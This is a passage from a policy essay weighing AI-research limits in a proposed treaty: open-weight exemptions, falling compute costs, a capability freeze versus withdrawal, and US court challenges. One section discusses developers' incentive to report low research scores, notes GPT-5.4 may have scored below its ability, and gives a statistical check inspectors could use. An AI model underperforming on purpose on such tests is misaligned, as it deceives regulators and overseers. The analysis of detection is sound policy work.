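An exemption would also reward developers for giving up control. Opus 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners manage, so Anthropic could withdraw it from every customer if ordered to. K3's weights would remain on customers' machines even if Moonshot closed down. The clause would therefore remove Opus 5, which Anthropic can still monitor, but leave K3 in use even though nobody can monitor it. American legislators might find this especially hard to accept because K3 is Chinese.

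Weak entanglement would only partly solve this problem. Moonshot could release a version of K3 that complied with the limit, but nobody who had the original version would need to switch. The freeze and purpose clauses avoid the problem for existing models because both apply only to building new models.

### The incentive to show low research scores

AI companies now benefit from high research scores, which attract customers and staff, but under the score clause they would benefit from low ones. A high score would still show that a model can do research, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. GPT-5.4 may have scored below its ability in the Connect Four trials.

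Inspectors could compare a model's research score with its general score. Let both be in standard units, and suppose they have a correlation of $\rho$ across existing models. A model with a general score of 2 should then have a research score of about $2\rho$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If its developer reports a research score of 0, the number of standard deviations by which that falls short is

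$$z=\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

At $\rho=0.9$, $z$ is about 4.1, and fewer than one such model in 50,000 would score so low by chance. An inspector would have good reason to test the model again with better tools and more time. At $\rho=0.68$, $z$ is about 1.9, and roughly 3 percent of such models would score that low by chance, so the result would be much weaker grounds for suspicion. Strong entanglement makes the score clause harder to obey but false compliance easier to notice.

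The comparison is seriously flawed because it uses models whose developers had no reason to keep research ability low. A company that found an honest way to separate the abilities would produce the pattern that inspectors considered suspicious. It would then have to let them examine its training data and repeat its tests, a heavy burden for a company that had done what the treaty's drafters wanted.

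The freeze clause creates a similar incentive for general scores, but customers limit it. A company has to persuade them that its new model is worth buying, and they will soon notice if the model is much better than its official rating. But few customers would notice that a model was better at AI research than its developer had reported.

### A fixed limit and falling costs

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, by a factor of 750 in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

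If the average rate continued, a job that costs $K_0$ now would cost

$$K(t)=\frac{K_0}{13^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. A project that requires $1 million worth of model use today would cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. Inspectors who began by supervising a handful of large companies would eventually have to supervise universities, small firms and hobbyists.

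Under the score clause, the number of banned products would grow each year even if the best models stopped improving. Opus 5 and Sol are among their companies' stronger models, but cheaper ones will probably pass 0.15 soon. If entanglement is strong, the clause would first ban the best coding assistants, then the mid-priced ones, and finally the models that run on a laptop. A legislature that had accepted a ban on a few expensive products might not accept the later bans.

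Governments could raise the limit every year to protect cheap products, but that would permit the research ability they wanted to prevent. They could instead keep the limit and try to slow the fall in costs by restricting efficiency research. Customers benefit from efficiency more than from almost anything else in AI, so this restriction would be unpopular for the same reason as the original ban.

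The freeze clause would stop anyone from building a model better than today's best, but almost everybody could eventually afford one as good. As costs fell, a company with a fixed budget could also run 13 times as many copies after a year and 169 times as many after two. If those copies did AI research, the research could speed up while every model stayed below the limit. The real increase in copies would be smaller if part of the fall in cost came from lower profit margins, which do not free any computing power. Even so, a government should freeze ability only at a level it would accept in widespread use and in many copies.

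### A freeze compared with a withdrawal

In the short run, a freeze at the present level would cost much less than a ban that withdrew existing products. Suppose customers value the models still legal under the score clause at $60 billion a year, today's best models at $100 billion, and the models they would otherwise get next year at $150 billion. The score clause would cost them $90 billion next year and the freeze $50 billion. The $40 billion difference is the value they would lose by having to replace today's best models with those still legal under the score clause.

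Withdrawal would also cause problems that these figures leave out. Companies that have built agents into their software and retrained staff to work with them would have to undo that work. People also tend to resent losing something they already use more than never getting an improvement, which would make the treaty harder for politicians to defend.

Businesses are still far from exhausting what existing models can do. A July 2026 Semafor column about Plan A, the proposal for a US-China slowdown, argued that present capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped that day. Most of the benefit would require more data centres and other infrastructure, which a freeze on ability would allow. Anthropic could keep selling Opus 5 to new customers and buying from its suppliers.

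A freeze would still give up possible benefits of more advanced AI, such as the faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases that IFP lists. Customers would be left with agents that still fail at many long projects. Investors would lose too, because the companies' share prices and spending commitments are based on the expectation that the models will keep improving. Carlsmith adds that progress could build up during a pause, for instance as chips improve, and arrive all at once when the pause ends, before society has adapted.

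Drafters could get much of the advantage of a freeze by setting the limit in the score clause just above the best existing model's score, for instance at 0.26 if Opus 5 had the highest score. No product would have to leave the market. If entanglement were strong, frontier development would soon stop, much as it would under the freeze clause. If it were weak, developers could keep improving their products as long as research scores stayed below 0.26. This version would restrict development no more than a freeze, and possibly much less, but it would rely on a research test that developers have a strong incentive to do badly on.

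### Challenges in US courts

Companies would probably challenge any of these clauses in American courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers two kinds of restriction. Under approval regulation, a company would need the government's permission to train or release a model, much as an aircraft maker needs approval for a new design. Under classification, the government would make some AI research secret, as it does with nuclear research. Scher works at MIRI, and he and Mark both consider the two policies sound, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

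Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment's protection of speech to cover the algorithms behind AI models but probably not the weights. The closest precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. Arms-export rules required him to get a licence to publish it, and he argued that this restricted his speech. A district court agreed. Mark and Scher report that the appeals court did not accept that object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine, counts as speech. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open.

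A limit on models would therefore be easier to defend than a limit on research. But a government that froze model ability would come under pressure to restrict better algorithms as training costs fell. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing such research as a classic prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it occurs. Courts presume these orders unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper that makes training 10 percent cheaper would hardly meet that standard by itself, even if a hundred such papers together defeated the treaty.

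Approval regulation would have better prospects, but Congress would have to create it. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic and political importance. Inseparability would make that authority especially hard to show under a narrow law. Suppose Congress passed the purpose clause believing that it covered a few specialised projects, and an agency later concluded that it covered every frontier coding model. Anthropic could argue that Congress had never clearly authorised anyone to halt an industry in which one company earns $17 billion a quarter. That argument would be weaker against the freeze clause, which states its effect openly.

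Mark and Scher also warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. This would affect the score clause most, because tests become less useful as models improve and developers learn what is in them. If an agency had to propose each new test, consult the public and defend the result in court, its replacement for AI4AI-Bench might already be out of date when it was finished.
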